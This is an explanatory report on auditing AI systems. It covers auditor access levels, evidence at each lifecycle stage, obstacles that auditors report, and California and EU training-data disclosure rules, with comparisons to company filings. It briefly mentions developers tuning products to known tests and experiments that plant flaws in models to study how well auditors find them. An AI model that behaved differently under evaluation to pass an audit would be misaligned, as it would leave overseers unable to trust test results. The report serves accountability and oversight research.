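# Challenges in Auditing AI Systems, from Data Collection to Deployment

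## What an AI audit is and what it examines at each stage

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated claim, rule or standard, by someone who reports a conclusion. The organisation under examination is the auditee. AI systems now contribute to decisions on hiring, lending, medical care and criminal justice, and the people affected can seldom examine the systems themselves. An audit gives that task to someone better able to do it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists the EU's AI Act, its Digital Services Act and New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software among the laws that require some kind of audit.

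AI auditing has roots in studies of discrimination, in which researchers sent out two testers who differed in only one respect and compared how each was treated. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) recounts that Sandvig and colleagues proposed examining algorithms in a similar way in 2014, with methods ranging from reading the code to having real or simulated users interact with the system. Some writers still use "audit" only in the narrow sense described in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), which is examining a system's outputs for different inputs. Cen and Alur use a wider sense that covers how the system was developed as well as how it behaves. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, quotes a definition from Birhane and colleagues in which an audit also aims at accountability, so that somebody has to answer for the result.

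### Audits, tests and company statements

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, useful for comparing models. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find inputs that make it misbehave. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat both as evaluations that supply evidence for an audit, which is the formal process around them. A high benchmark score for reading comprehension doesn't show whether a hiring tool marks down applicants with foreign names. Red-teaming might find such a case, but it wouldn't show how common the failure is, and it can miss failures if the team looks in the wrong place. Developers can also tune a product to a test they know. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleaner in tests than on the road.

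A company's statement about its own product can draw on everything its staff know, but it isn't independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes outside audits of the leading AI developers. It separates verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or its maker. An audit may involve either. The difference matters when a company's claims are too thin to be worth verifying, as in the paper's example, "we thought about safety before deploying this system", because the auditor then has only an outside standard to test against.

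Such standards are scarce. The European Commission asked for technical standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. A badly run audit, or one against a weak standard, can do harm because saying that a system has been audited makes a faulty product seem more trustworthy, a problem critics call audit washing.

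### Kinds of access

Suppose a retail chain ranks job applicants using software sold by a vendor. The software is built on a language model, a program that learned to interpret and produce language from vast amounts of text. The vendor bought access to the model from a large AI company and trained it further on records of past hiring decisions. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the system. The AI company is the developer of the model, and the vendor is the developer of the ranking system.

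Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds to an input. When the model processes a CV, it also computes intermediate values called activations. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, for example by submitting two CVs that differ only in the name and comparing their scores. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as the probability the model gave to each possible score, so a slight preference is visible even when both CVs get the same score. An auditor with white-box access can inspect weights and activations, and could look for signs that the model encodes an applicant's sex even when the CV doesn't mention it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also counts the freedom to train the model further as white-box access, since further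 training can bring out dormant abilities.

None of this covers documents, data, logs or staff, and writers disagree on how to classify access to them. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* counts training data as part of white-box access. Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. Their separation is more useful, since an auditor can have all of a model's weights without knowing how they were made. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests such access could extend to event logs from the live system, records of computing use, board minutes, approval emails, interviews with executives and informal conversations with employees.

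An auditor can learn how a model behaves only by testing the finished model, because documents and data are not enough. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce many different models, which vary in accuracy and fairness depending on the training settings and even the initial weights. But the finished model contains no evidence of what its makers knew or intended, which much of US law takes into account. Researchers have begun to study experimentally how much access auditors need.

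### Who does the auditing

According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal auditors work for the organisation they audit and usually have white-box access. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises Raji and colleagues' SMACTR framework for internal audits, which covers scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, and relies on access to engineers and design documents. However, internal auditors report their findings to their employer, who may or may not publish them.

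Contracted third parties are outside specialists whom the auditee hires. They typically get grey-box access under terms set by a contract. In an embedded assessment, an outside evaluator works on the developer's premises with access to internal systems and staff. Terms vary in the literature, and Cen and Alur call hired outsiders "external" auditors and reserve "third-party" for people whom the auditee has not hired.

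Regulators can demand access that other auditors have to request. *Article 74* of the EU's AI Act entitles national authorities to full access to the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk AI system, as far as their task requires. They can also obtain the source code on a reasoned request if they need it to judge whether the system conforms to the Act and other conditions are met. Hiring software is classed as high-risk, but the requirements for it apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note on the 2026 amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

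Outside researchers and journalists have black-box access at best, and sometimes do not tell the auditee about the audit. *A Code-Level Audit of X* cites a list of five methods for auditing online platforms, and only one, reading the code, examines the system's internals. The others use outputs, which researchers collect by copying pages automatically, simulating users or asking volunteers. An outsider would have even less information about the retailer's software. Anyone can send in a pair of invented CVs, but the score goes to the recruiter. The researcher sees only an invitation or a rejection, and a human may have made that final decision.

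### The lifecycle of the hiring system

An AI system passes through design, data collection and preparation, training, testing before release, deployment, and later updates and monitoring. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, part of the AI Act, lists the technical documentation that the maker of a high-risk system must keep about these stages. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), written for the EU's data protection board, gives a longer list of questions. For the retailer's software, the two lists amount to roughly the following.

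| Stage | Evidence an auditor would want | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Intended purpose; what the ranking optimises for; alternatives considered | Vendor; retailer, for its reasons to buy |
| Data collection and preparation | Sources, permissions and labels of the hiring records; origin of the language model's training text | Vendor for the records; AI company for the text |
| Training | Code and settings; saved versions of the model; changes to the bought-in model | AI company for the original model; vendor for the further training |
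| Testing before release | Test data; dated and signed results; accuracy for different groups of applicants | Vendor; AI company, for its own tests |
| Deployment | Version in use; logs of CVs and scores; what recruiters did with the ranking | Retailer and vendor |
| Later updates and monitoring | Change records; repeated tests; complaints | All three companies; applicants, for complaints they made |

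At the design stage, much depends on what the vendor chose to predict. A system that learns whom recruiters hired in the past will pick up their preferences, including the unlawful ones, while one that learns who stayed in the job for two years predicts retention instead. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave a "reaction" five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. This unintentionally amplified emotional content, and the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with the design documents could have questioned that choice much earlier. However, Galdon Clavell notes that an audit examines an existing system, and so does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. The checklist does include a question on whether the auditee considered other options.

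The bought-in model complicates the data and training stages. The vendor can produce its hiring records and explain who labelled them, but it can pass on only what the AI company chose to disclose about the text used to train the language model. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of checklists on the EU's code-sharing platform, advises users of third-party systems to ask their vendor about data sources, but here the vendor would have to ask the AI company in turn. A regulator has a further option that an auditor hired by the retailer does not. Under the AI Act as published in 2024 (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), an authority that cannot get the information it needs about a general-purpose model may turn to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, which must hand over whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

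Tests before release show how the software treated CVs the vendor picked, which may look little like the ones the retailer receives. After release, an auditor has more to examine than the model. Galdon Clavell distinguishes the model from the system, which is the whole technology around it, and from the process, which extends to the decision and its use. The retailer's model produces a score, the system turns scores into a list on a recruiter's screen, and the process ends with an interview or a rejection. A small difference in scores between men and women can become a large difference in interviews if recruiters read only the top of the list. The evidence for that is in the retailer's records, so an audit of the vendor alone would miss it. Later, the AI company may replace its model, the vendor may retrain the ranking, and the retailer may change its cut-off score, each without knowing everything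 the other two have changed.

### Four obstacles

The first obstacle is opacity. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three causes. One is secrecy, where the vendor knows how the ranking works but will not say, whether to protect its trade or to keep applicants from gaming it. Another is lack of expertise, because a judge or a works council may be unable to read the code even if the vendor discloses it. The third is that nobody fully understands some models. Such a model orders two CVs by doing arithmetic on billions of weights. No single weight encodes a rule such as "prefer recent experience", and even the engineers who trained the model may be unable to explain the order. A court order can end secrecy and a hired expert can read the code, but neither can make such a model understandable.

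Limits on access differ from opacity, because an auditor may know which file contains the answer and still not get it. Cen and Alur trace these limits to trade secrets, privacy and security, and show that some are written into law. California's privacy act, for instance, provides that its section on risk assessments does not require a business to reveal trade secrets. Finding no problems through black-box queries alone justifies less confidence than finding none after examining weights and logs and interviewing staff. Staufer and colleagues therefore want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes graded assurance levels.

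Audit results also go out of date because of drift, a change over time in a system's behaviour or in the data it receives. An update may change the system, or the inputs may change while the system stays the same. For example, a ranking system that the vendor tuned on CVs people wrote themselves may behave differently once most applicants use a chatbot to write theirs. Staufer and colleagues suggest that auditors name in advance the changes that would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new context of use.

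Training data are hard to verify even for an auditor who receives them. Data provenance is the record of where data came from, under what terms, and what anyone did to them afterwards, and a model's weights don't include it. The auditor has to trust the developer's claim that this is the complete data set used to train the model, or find a way to test it. If a company says it never trained its model on CVs copied from a job site without permission, the main evidence is the company's own files, and a missing entry could mean either that the copying never happened or that nobody recorded it.

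### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers have studied these obstacles in several ways. Surveys and interviews record what auditors say stops them, but not whether an audit would have come out differently without the obstacle. Reviews of published documents can establish what a company has disclosed, but not whether it is true. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), on audits of social media platforms, adds that auditors can learn from documents what a system was designed to do, and from simulated users what it does. Statistical tests can give evidence, with some rate of error, that a particular text was in a model's training data, but they do not recover the whole dataset. A mathematical proof can show that no auditor with a certain kind of access can succeed, provided that real systems meet its assumptions. In experiments, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and compare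 how well auditors with different kinds of access find it, though planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident. Measurements of deployed systems avoid that problem, but they hold only for the period when they were taken and seldom explain the behaviour they record. Case reports on single audits can show how secrecy, contracts and missing data combine in practice, but not how typical the case is.

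## What auditors say stops them: surveys, interviews and pilots

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues sent a survey to contacts at 189 organisations connected with AI auditing and interviewed ten leading people in the field. Of the 152 people who answered the survey, 56 had taken part in an audit. These auditors said the two main barriers were companies that do not agree to be audited and the cost of an audit.

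Several interviewees attributed the reluctance to legal risk. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing company Parity, said that many legal teams think a company has some protection if it doesn't know how much its models discriminate. An internal audit lead at a social media company had been told more bluntly that an investigation would find a problem the company would then have to fix.

Auditors who get permission to audit a system may still be unable to change anything. Of the 43 auditors who answered a question about what they needed but did not have, 28 lacked a commitment from the auditee to fix problems by a set date, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before deployment. Fewer reported problems with access: 18 could not get post-release reports of harm, 17 could not get the system's outputs, 15 could not get its technical inputs, and 10 could not reach the people who built or ran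 it. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

These totals combine internal, contracted and independent auditors, who reported very different levels of access. No internal auditor reported lacking data or technical access, but 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of independent ones did. The survey reached only 16 contracted and 11 independent auditors, so these percentages represent few people, but the gap between them and internal auditors is wide.

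For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 auditors at 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. The auditors most often cited unclear regulation, together with a lack of proven methods. Clients asked how to interpret a rule, and the auditors could not tell them because regulators had not decided. One internal auditor had planned to define fairness, measure it and label each model fair or unfair, but gave up the idea after reading more about it. Another auditor said money was short because companies were not budgeting for work that no well-defined regulation required.

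The social media company's audit lead said in the 2022 field scan that there were no standards. The people Schiff and colleagues interviewed mentioned dozens of regulations, standards and frameworks, but still had to choose among them and turn them into tests themselves. The European standards for the AI Act are delayed and have not yet solved this problem.

### Records that nobody kept

Many of the companies these auditors worked with could not say where their data were, how they had collected them or which models used them. Some had no list of their own models and no record of why they had built them the way they did. One American auditor found it frightening that nobody at such companies could locate the data or the people who had decided on trade-offs. Other auditors said their clients were nowhere near ready for an audit, and the auditors spent much of their time persuading them to start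 keeping basic records.

In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson trace these gaps to working habits. Developers often work on several projects at once and tend to regard documentation as slow, optional and unnecessary. In healthcare and other heavily regulated fields, authorities enforce rules on what staff must record, but the requirements for AI are vaguer. Poor records also hide who was responsible for a decision, and the review notes that companies sometimes obscure this on purpose, citing trade secrets. Its evidence comes from earlier publications, so it can't show how many companies do this. In 2026, Vadlamani and colleagues still described data provenance tracking as fragmented.

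*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) piloted an audit procedure on projects from two members of etami, a consortium on trustworthy AI. The first project was a supplier's software for calibrating a safety-critical component. It gave engineers a ranked list of settings, and they chose one and applied it by hand. The software was close to release, and the auditors did not examine all the data and models used to develop it. Some no longer existed in accessible form, and the auditors had also chosen to leave data management out of the audit, on the grounds that the existing data pipeline had already had plenty of scrutiny.

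The second project was GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people. The auditors looked at its vision software, which analyses a patient's face during rehabilitation exercises and stops the exercise if it detects pain. They came too early for a full audit because the research team had not yet produced enough data, models or records. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should check whether a system is auditable before planning the work, and should start talking to developers early, because tracing the cause of a failure becomes harder and more expensive later. Two projects are too few to show how common either problem is, especially since both teams had volunteered.

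Even a skilled auditor usually cannot reconstruct a missing record from what is left, because preparing data destroys information. Suppose the hiring software's vendor starts with 100,000 past applications, deletes those with missing fields, merges duplicates and keeps 80,000. An auditor who receives only the cleaned file cannot tell whether the deletions fell mostly on older applicants or on people with foreign qualifications, because many different starting files and deletion rules would have produced the same 80,000 rows. If the vendor still has the original file and the code, the auditor can run the cleaning again, but the vendor may have deleted the originals, perhaps to comply with a limit on how long it may keep applicants' data.

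Training also loses information, because each step changes the weights and the earlier values are lost unless the developer saves a copy. If the vendor trained ten versions of its ranking model and kept one, an auditor can test that version but cannot find out whether a discarded one treated women better. Repeating the training would require the same data, code, settings and random starting values. Even exact copies would not show why the vendor chose the version it kept, though the people who made the choice might remember if they still work there.

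Missing logs cause the same difficulty after release. The calibration software did not record which settings the engineers picked, so the auditors could not check whether engineers simply accepted the first suggestion. For future audits, they recommended logging the choices, or shuffling the list in a trial to see whether engineers still picked the top suggestion.

Some checks are fairly simple if developers keep the right records during development. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the records an auditor would want from each stage. Logs of data filtering should state each rule and how much data it removed, and developers should save the model at set points during training. An auditor can then use a cryptographic check, which works like a digital fingerprint, to confirm that the company released the same model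 it tested for safety.

### Tools, data and legal threats

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 audit tools, ranging from checklists to software, and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. They sorted the tools by the part of an audit each supports, but the paper contains two sets of counts, neither of which adds up to 390. The largest group, with 184 or 194 tools, helps auditors choose standards and document systems. Another 116 or 126 measure or explain how a model performs. There are 43 or 45 for discovering harms and 42 or 43 for collecting data from outside, but only 12 or 13 that give auditors controlled access to a company's models or data. Another 13 or 14 support campaigning on the results, and just two support communicating them. The imbalance is large in both sets of counts.

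Auditors can lack what they need even where many tools exist. Seventy-five of the tools for standards are statements of principle or similar documents, which are much easier to produce than a working system for sharing confidential data. The search also found no tool for managing or cleaning the data auditors receive, although this work takes much of their time. One government auditor said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant, whether it made sense to combine them, and what to measure.

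Companies built three quarters of the tools for controlled access, and the interviewees did not trust them much. They said companies often left out where data came from, how it was sampled or which version of a model was involved. Some companies ask auditors to explain their purpose before granting access, which gives the company a chance to prepare. An auditor at a civil society group complained that the people who get access are usually those willing to praise the technology. Access can also become too expensive, as happened when Reddit and Twitter began charging for data that researchers had used.

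Outsiders who collect data themselves face legal threats. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with the help of volunteers. Outside researchers in the US worry most about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which may make it a crime to break a website's terms of service. A federal court ruled in 2020 that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the act, but a journalist interviewed for the field scan said that courts were still divided and the legal threat remained.

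Another journalist interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues called inside access a potential trap, because the company controls what outsiders see. This journalist preferred to study a system's outputs, since those are what affect people. That makes sense for a reporter investigating whether a system does harm, but the auditors in the etami pilots could not have learned from outputs what had happened to the missing data.

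### Internal auditors

Auditors employed by the company avoid many of these difficulties. Gomez and colleagues propose that frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, set up internal audit functions like those common in banks and listed firms. Such a unit reports to the board and, under professional standards, may see any record it needs. It would check the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and the company's governance, including who can approve a release.

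Checking only one of these can mislead. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents before its data breach in 2017, but it had left known weaknesses in its software unrepaired. An auditor who read only the policies might have been satisfied. Gomez and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a control is sensibly designed and whether it works. Auditors can judge the design from policies and procedures, but they need interviews, incident records and logs to judge whether the control works. If auditors can't get enough evidence for "reasonable assurance", the normal aim of an audit, they should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing.

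Even internal auditors might not see everything at a frontier company, because a stolen copy of a model's weights could do great harm. The proposal would let selected auditors examine sensitive material in a closed computing environment that prevents copying, or for a limited time. Speed is another problem. Internal auditors normally review high-risk areas once a year, but major models come out roughly every 110 days, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks.

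Independence is the harder problem. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists employment by the auditee as one way auditors have been compromised. At an AI company, the people best able to audit a safety control may be the ones who recently helped design it, so Gomez and colleagues want a waiting period before those people can audit it. The social media company's audit lead said the team was safest in the risk and compliance department, but that this was also the worst place for it because model builders hated working with that department. Publication is also limited. Schiff and colleagues found that auditors, whether internal or hired, wrote almost entirely for readers inside the company.

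Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement in which a chief auditor on the company's staff brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see. This could combine knowledge of the company with some outside scrutiny, but it would take more coordination. The argument for it is based on practice in other industries, and nobody has yet shown that the arrangement works at a frontier AI company.

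*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of systems with several connected parts, found that nearly 75% took an internal approach. It suggests that insiders dominate because they have the necessary access. Only a quarter of the audits discussed vendors' involvement.

### How far to trust these accounts

The survey and interviews are at least about three years old, and their participants were not a random sample. Ninety of the 152 survey respondents were in the US. Ojewale and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks and referrals, and held 22 of their 27 interviews in North America and the rest in Europe. Schiff and colleagues approached 100 people, of whom 34 agreed to take part. All of them came from the private sector, and many did consulting as well as auditing. Consultants have a commercial reason to say that clients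 need more help with their records, whether or not it is true.

Auditors also stand to gain from laws that require audits and give them more access. Respondents to the field scan, who included auditors and others, ranked compulsory audits first among 13 proposals for regulation and formal accreditation of auditors in the bottom three. But self-interest does not easily explain some of the auditors' answers. One survey statement said that audits for bias should focus on unequal outcomes, and that the code and methods behind a system are unimportant. Among all respondents, 74% disagreed, but only 33% of internal auditors and 38% of independent ones did. Auditors who merely wanted more access would have had good reason to disagree. Better access also would not meet the most common unmet need, a commitment to fix problems.

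Auditors can sincerely ask for more access than a particular audit requires. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that extra data or computing power may allow important audits even when a company withholds its model. By contrast, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* points out that auditors of IT systems and regulators of medical devices get full access despite concerns about intellectual property. That weakens the claim that trade secrets make AI audits impossible, but it supports giving access to auditors bound by professional or legal rules more than to anyone who asks.

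Evidence from audited companies comes mainly from staff who work on audits, so what is known about the managers who turn auditors away comes mostly from other people's accounts. Those who did speak raised practical objections. Alex Vaughan of pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job candidates, said that its clients had no legal duty to test for bias against very small groups, and that such groups provide too few cases for reliable results. Frida Polli, the company's chief executive, feared that correcting a model for combinations of traits, such as race and sex together, might itself break discrimination law. An interviewee at a large technology company worried that if a model was improved during an evaluation, the published results might describe a different version from the one people were using.

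### Obstacles by stage

None of these studies asked auditors to rank obstacles for each stage of a system's life. The table orders them by the survey's counts where they exist, and otherwise by how prominent each problem was in the interviews and pilots. The survey combines all kinds of auditor, so its counts understate how much trouble outsiders have getting access. The counts may also overstate how much auditors would use what they lack. Of 43 auditors, 18 could not get reports of harm, but 35% of the 46 who answered a separate question did not use such reports or were unfamiliar with them.

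| Stage | Main obstacle reported | Next obstacle reported |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit, whatever the stage | Auditee does not agree to an audit | Cost, then unclear rules |
| Design | No record of why the company made its choices | Those who made them are hard to find |
| Data collection and preparation | Missing records of where data came from and which models used them | Data that take a long time to clean and interpret |
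| Training | No power to change engineering practices (22 of 43) | Missing lists of models; earlier versions no longer accessible |
| Testing before release | No power to require changes (23 of 43) | No agreed measures of fairness and other qualities |
| Deployment | No access to reports of harm (18 of 43) | No access to outputs (17 of 43); legal threats to outsiders |
| Later updates and monitoring | No commitment to fix problems by a set date (28 of 43) | System withdrawn, or last year's measures out of date |

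## What published training data and disclosures let outsiders check

Auditors who cannot get a company's internal records can still examine what it publishes. Some developers publish their training data, and outsiders have found serious problems in it that the people who compiled it had missed.

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for images of child sexual abuse for *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Thiel started with entries that LAION's software had rated as probably unsafe, and used Microsoft's PhotoDNA service to compare the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. Thiel also looked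 for images that closely resembled the matches. The search produced 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

Browsing was unlikely to turn up any of these 3,226 images. Looking at every image in the dataset for one second would take 185 years, and a random sample of 100,000 would have had only about a 5% chance of including even one of them. Thiel regarded the total as an undercount because PhotoDNA recognises only images already in its records, LAION's ratings were imperfect and many links no longer worked. LAION took the dataset down, then reissued it in August 2024 without 2,236 links to suspected abuse images. It could not recall copies already downloaded or undo the training of existing models.

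The licences of public datasets are often unclear too. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets used for the further training of language models. They traced each dataset from its hosting site to its creators' own pages and papers. The hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the licences listed there had error rates above 50%. Checking the creators' sources cut the share of datasets without a known licence to about 30%.

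Licence terms are often lost when people copy datasets into larger ones. Someone may release a set of exam questions for non-commercial use, and someone else may merge it with ten others and post the result without that restriction. The initiative's follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), found restrictive licences on fewer than a third of datasets, although more than 80% of the content came from sources that restricted commercial use.

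Even a thorough audit of a public dataset can't establish what a particular model learned from, because developers usually filter a dataset before training and few publish the filtered version. An outsider who knows that a company used LAION-5B can't tell from the public list whether the company's filters removed all of the 3,226 entries.

### California's twelve items

Most leading developers describe their training data but don't publish any of it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. In its 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year, partly because they had changed the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

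Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The bill covers systems released since 2022 and counts testing and fine-tuning (further training) as training, but it exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. The table compares the bill's twelve items with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a single page for all the company's systems. A token is a word or part of a word, and synthetic data are generated by an AI system.

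| Required item | OpenAI's answer | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | No; OpenAI names no source |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world | No; too general to test |
| Number of data points, in ranges if need be | "Trillions of tokens" | Only against estimates for similar models |
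| Types of data points | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | Partly, from what the products can do |
| Whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data | Some "may be protected by copyright" | No; "may" fits either case |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed them | Some come through partners | Partly, where contracts are public |
| Whether they include personal information | Some "may" | No; "may" fits either case |
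| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Some "may" | No; "may" fits either case |
| Cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy | No |
| When the developer collected them | From about 2018, still continuing | Partly, against other filings |
| When it first used them | 2021 | Partly, against release dates |
| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes | Only against its other filings |

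The dates are the easiest answers to check. OpenAI released GPT-3, which was trained largely on web text, in 2020, so a first-use date of 2021 makes sense only if it refers to the later systems that the law covers.

Anthropic's filing is longer but has similar gaps, Johnston argues in the critique *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, which quotes much of the filing. Anthropic puts the size of its datasets at "billions of tokens", which Johnston considers far too low because Meta had trained a model on 15 trillion tokens by 2024. For collection dates, Anthropic refers readers to the document it publishes with each model, but Johnston found no such dates in the one for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had also set out to buy and scan large numbers of books, but the filing lists only the web and outside suppliers as sources.

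A developer can answer the law's questions one by one and still be vague. The smaller developer Inflection AI numbers the answers in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) to match the law, but it lists its sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", which could describe almost any company's data.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers all stages of training. It requires more information than California does, including the websites from which a company copied the most material. The next table compares its main items with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).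 Common Crawl, which OpenAI mentions, is a non-profit's regularly updated copy of part of the web. A crawler is a program that copies web pages, and robots.txt is a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers what they may copy.

| Item in the template | OpenAI's answer | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, model and date of release in the EU | OpenAI Ireland; GPT-6 Astra; 3 September 2026 | Yes |
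| Earlier models it modifies | None | Not from public records |
| Amount of each kind of content, in three broad ranges | Top range for text, images, audio and video | Only for plausibility |
| Latest date of the data | No later than 6 August 2026 | Partly, by asking the model about recent events |
| Languages | Strong in English, "substantial" for EU languages | Hardly; OpenAI gives no shares |
| Large public datasets, with links | Common Crawl, without a link or version | No; each version holds different pages |
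| Whether it licensed data commercially | "Other" | Partly, where contracts are public |
| Other private datasets | "A diverse set of domains and contexts" | No |
| Crawlers, their behaviour and dates | GPTBot, designed to respect robots.txt; about March 2013 to May 2026 | Partly, by website owners |
| Top 10% of crawled domain names, by amount of content | Types of site, without names | No |
| User data | None from this model; possibly from ChatGPT and Codex users | No |
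| Synthetic data and the models that produced them | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, with unnamed internal and outside models | No |
| Other sources | Data made by staff, vendors and hired professionals | No |
| Respect for opt-outs | Its crawler follows robots.txt | Partly, by website owners |
| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters and fingerprint matching | No |

Website owners can test whether OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, obeys robots.txt by blocking it there and checking their server logs for later visits. A visit shows that OpenAI copied a page, but not that it used the page in training. Even if the logs show no visits, OpenAI could have obtained the text through Common Crawl or a supplier.

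Other entries raise questions that only OpenAI can answer. The company gives March 2013 as the start of its crawling, but it told California that it began collecting data in about 2018, and it did not exist until December 2015. The earlier date may refer to old web pages or to someone else's crawl. The Commission's form offers only "yes" and "no" for commercial licences, and OpenAI added a box for "other". OpenAI also says that it used public datasets of text, images, video and audio, but the only large one it lists is Common Crawl, for text. The Commission calls a dataset large if it exceeds 3% of the public data used for one kind of content. If OpenAI's list is complete, it must have used at least 34 public datasets for images alone, none of them above 3%. That is possible, but outsiders can't tell whether the list is complete.

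The missing domain names matter most to people who want to know whether a company used their work. The form includes instructions to list the names and a suggestion to attach a file, though OpenAI might defend its answer by pointing to the phrase "summarised narrative form" in the Commission's notice. The Commission also recommends that companies tell copyright holders on request whether they used material from a particular site, but this is voluntary.

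These gaps are common. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They scored five documents from other developers on 242 points, such as whether an entry was present and clear. They gave Apertus, an openly developed Swiss model, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. In August, the same Dublin group, AI Accountability Lab, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most Claude models a C and a D+.

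Companies must publish a summary of a model's training content by the day the model goes on sale in the EU. OpenAI did so for GPT-6 Astra, but some summaries came late. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, is marked as version 1 and dated 2 July 2026. Google had launched Gemini 3 the previous November, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

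The evaluators graded the answers on completeness and clarity, without the training data to check them against. Bria AI, which says it trains its image model only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness, partly because the template requires little information about licensed data. The grade is not evidence that all of Bria AI's training data is licensed, though that may well be true.

### Why companies say so little

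Companies most often cite trade secrets as the reason for withholding details of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over its training data law in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". CAIDP, a campaign group, objects on its page about the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This is a good answer to secrecy about individual works but a weaker one to secrecy about selection, because a company may have spent a lot of money learning which sources to combine and in what proportions. The European template allows for this by not asking for the exact mix.

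Copyright suits give companies another reason to be cautious about disclosure. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that disclosure may expose them to claims, and notes that copyright holders have to prove a company used their work. Without disclosure, many have little evidence to start from. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025), an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether a dataset contains their works, and pointed to the company's agreements with publishers. Such agreements help the publishers that have them, but a writer without one still can't find out whether a dataset contains their work.

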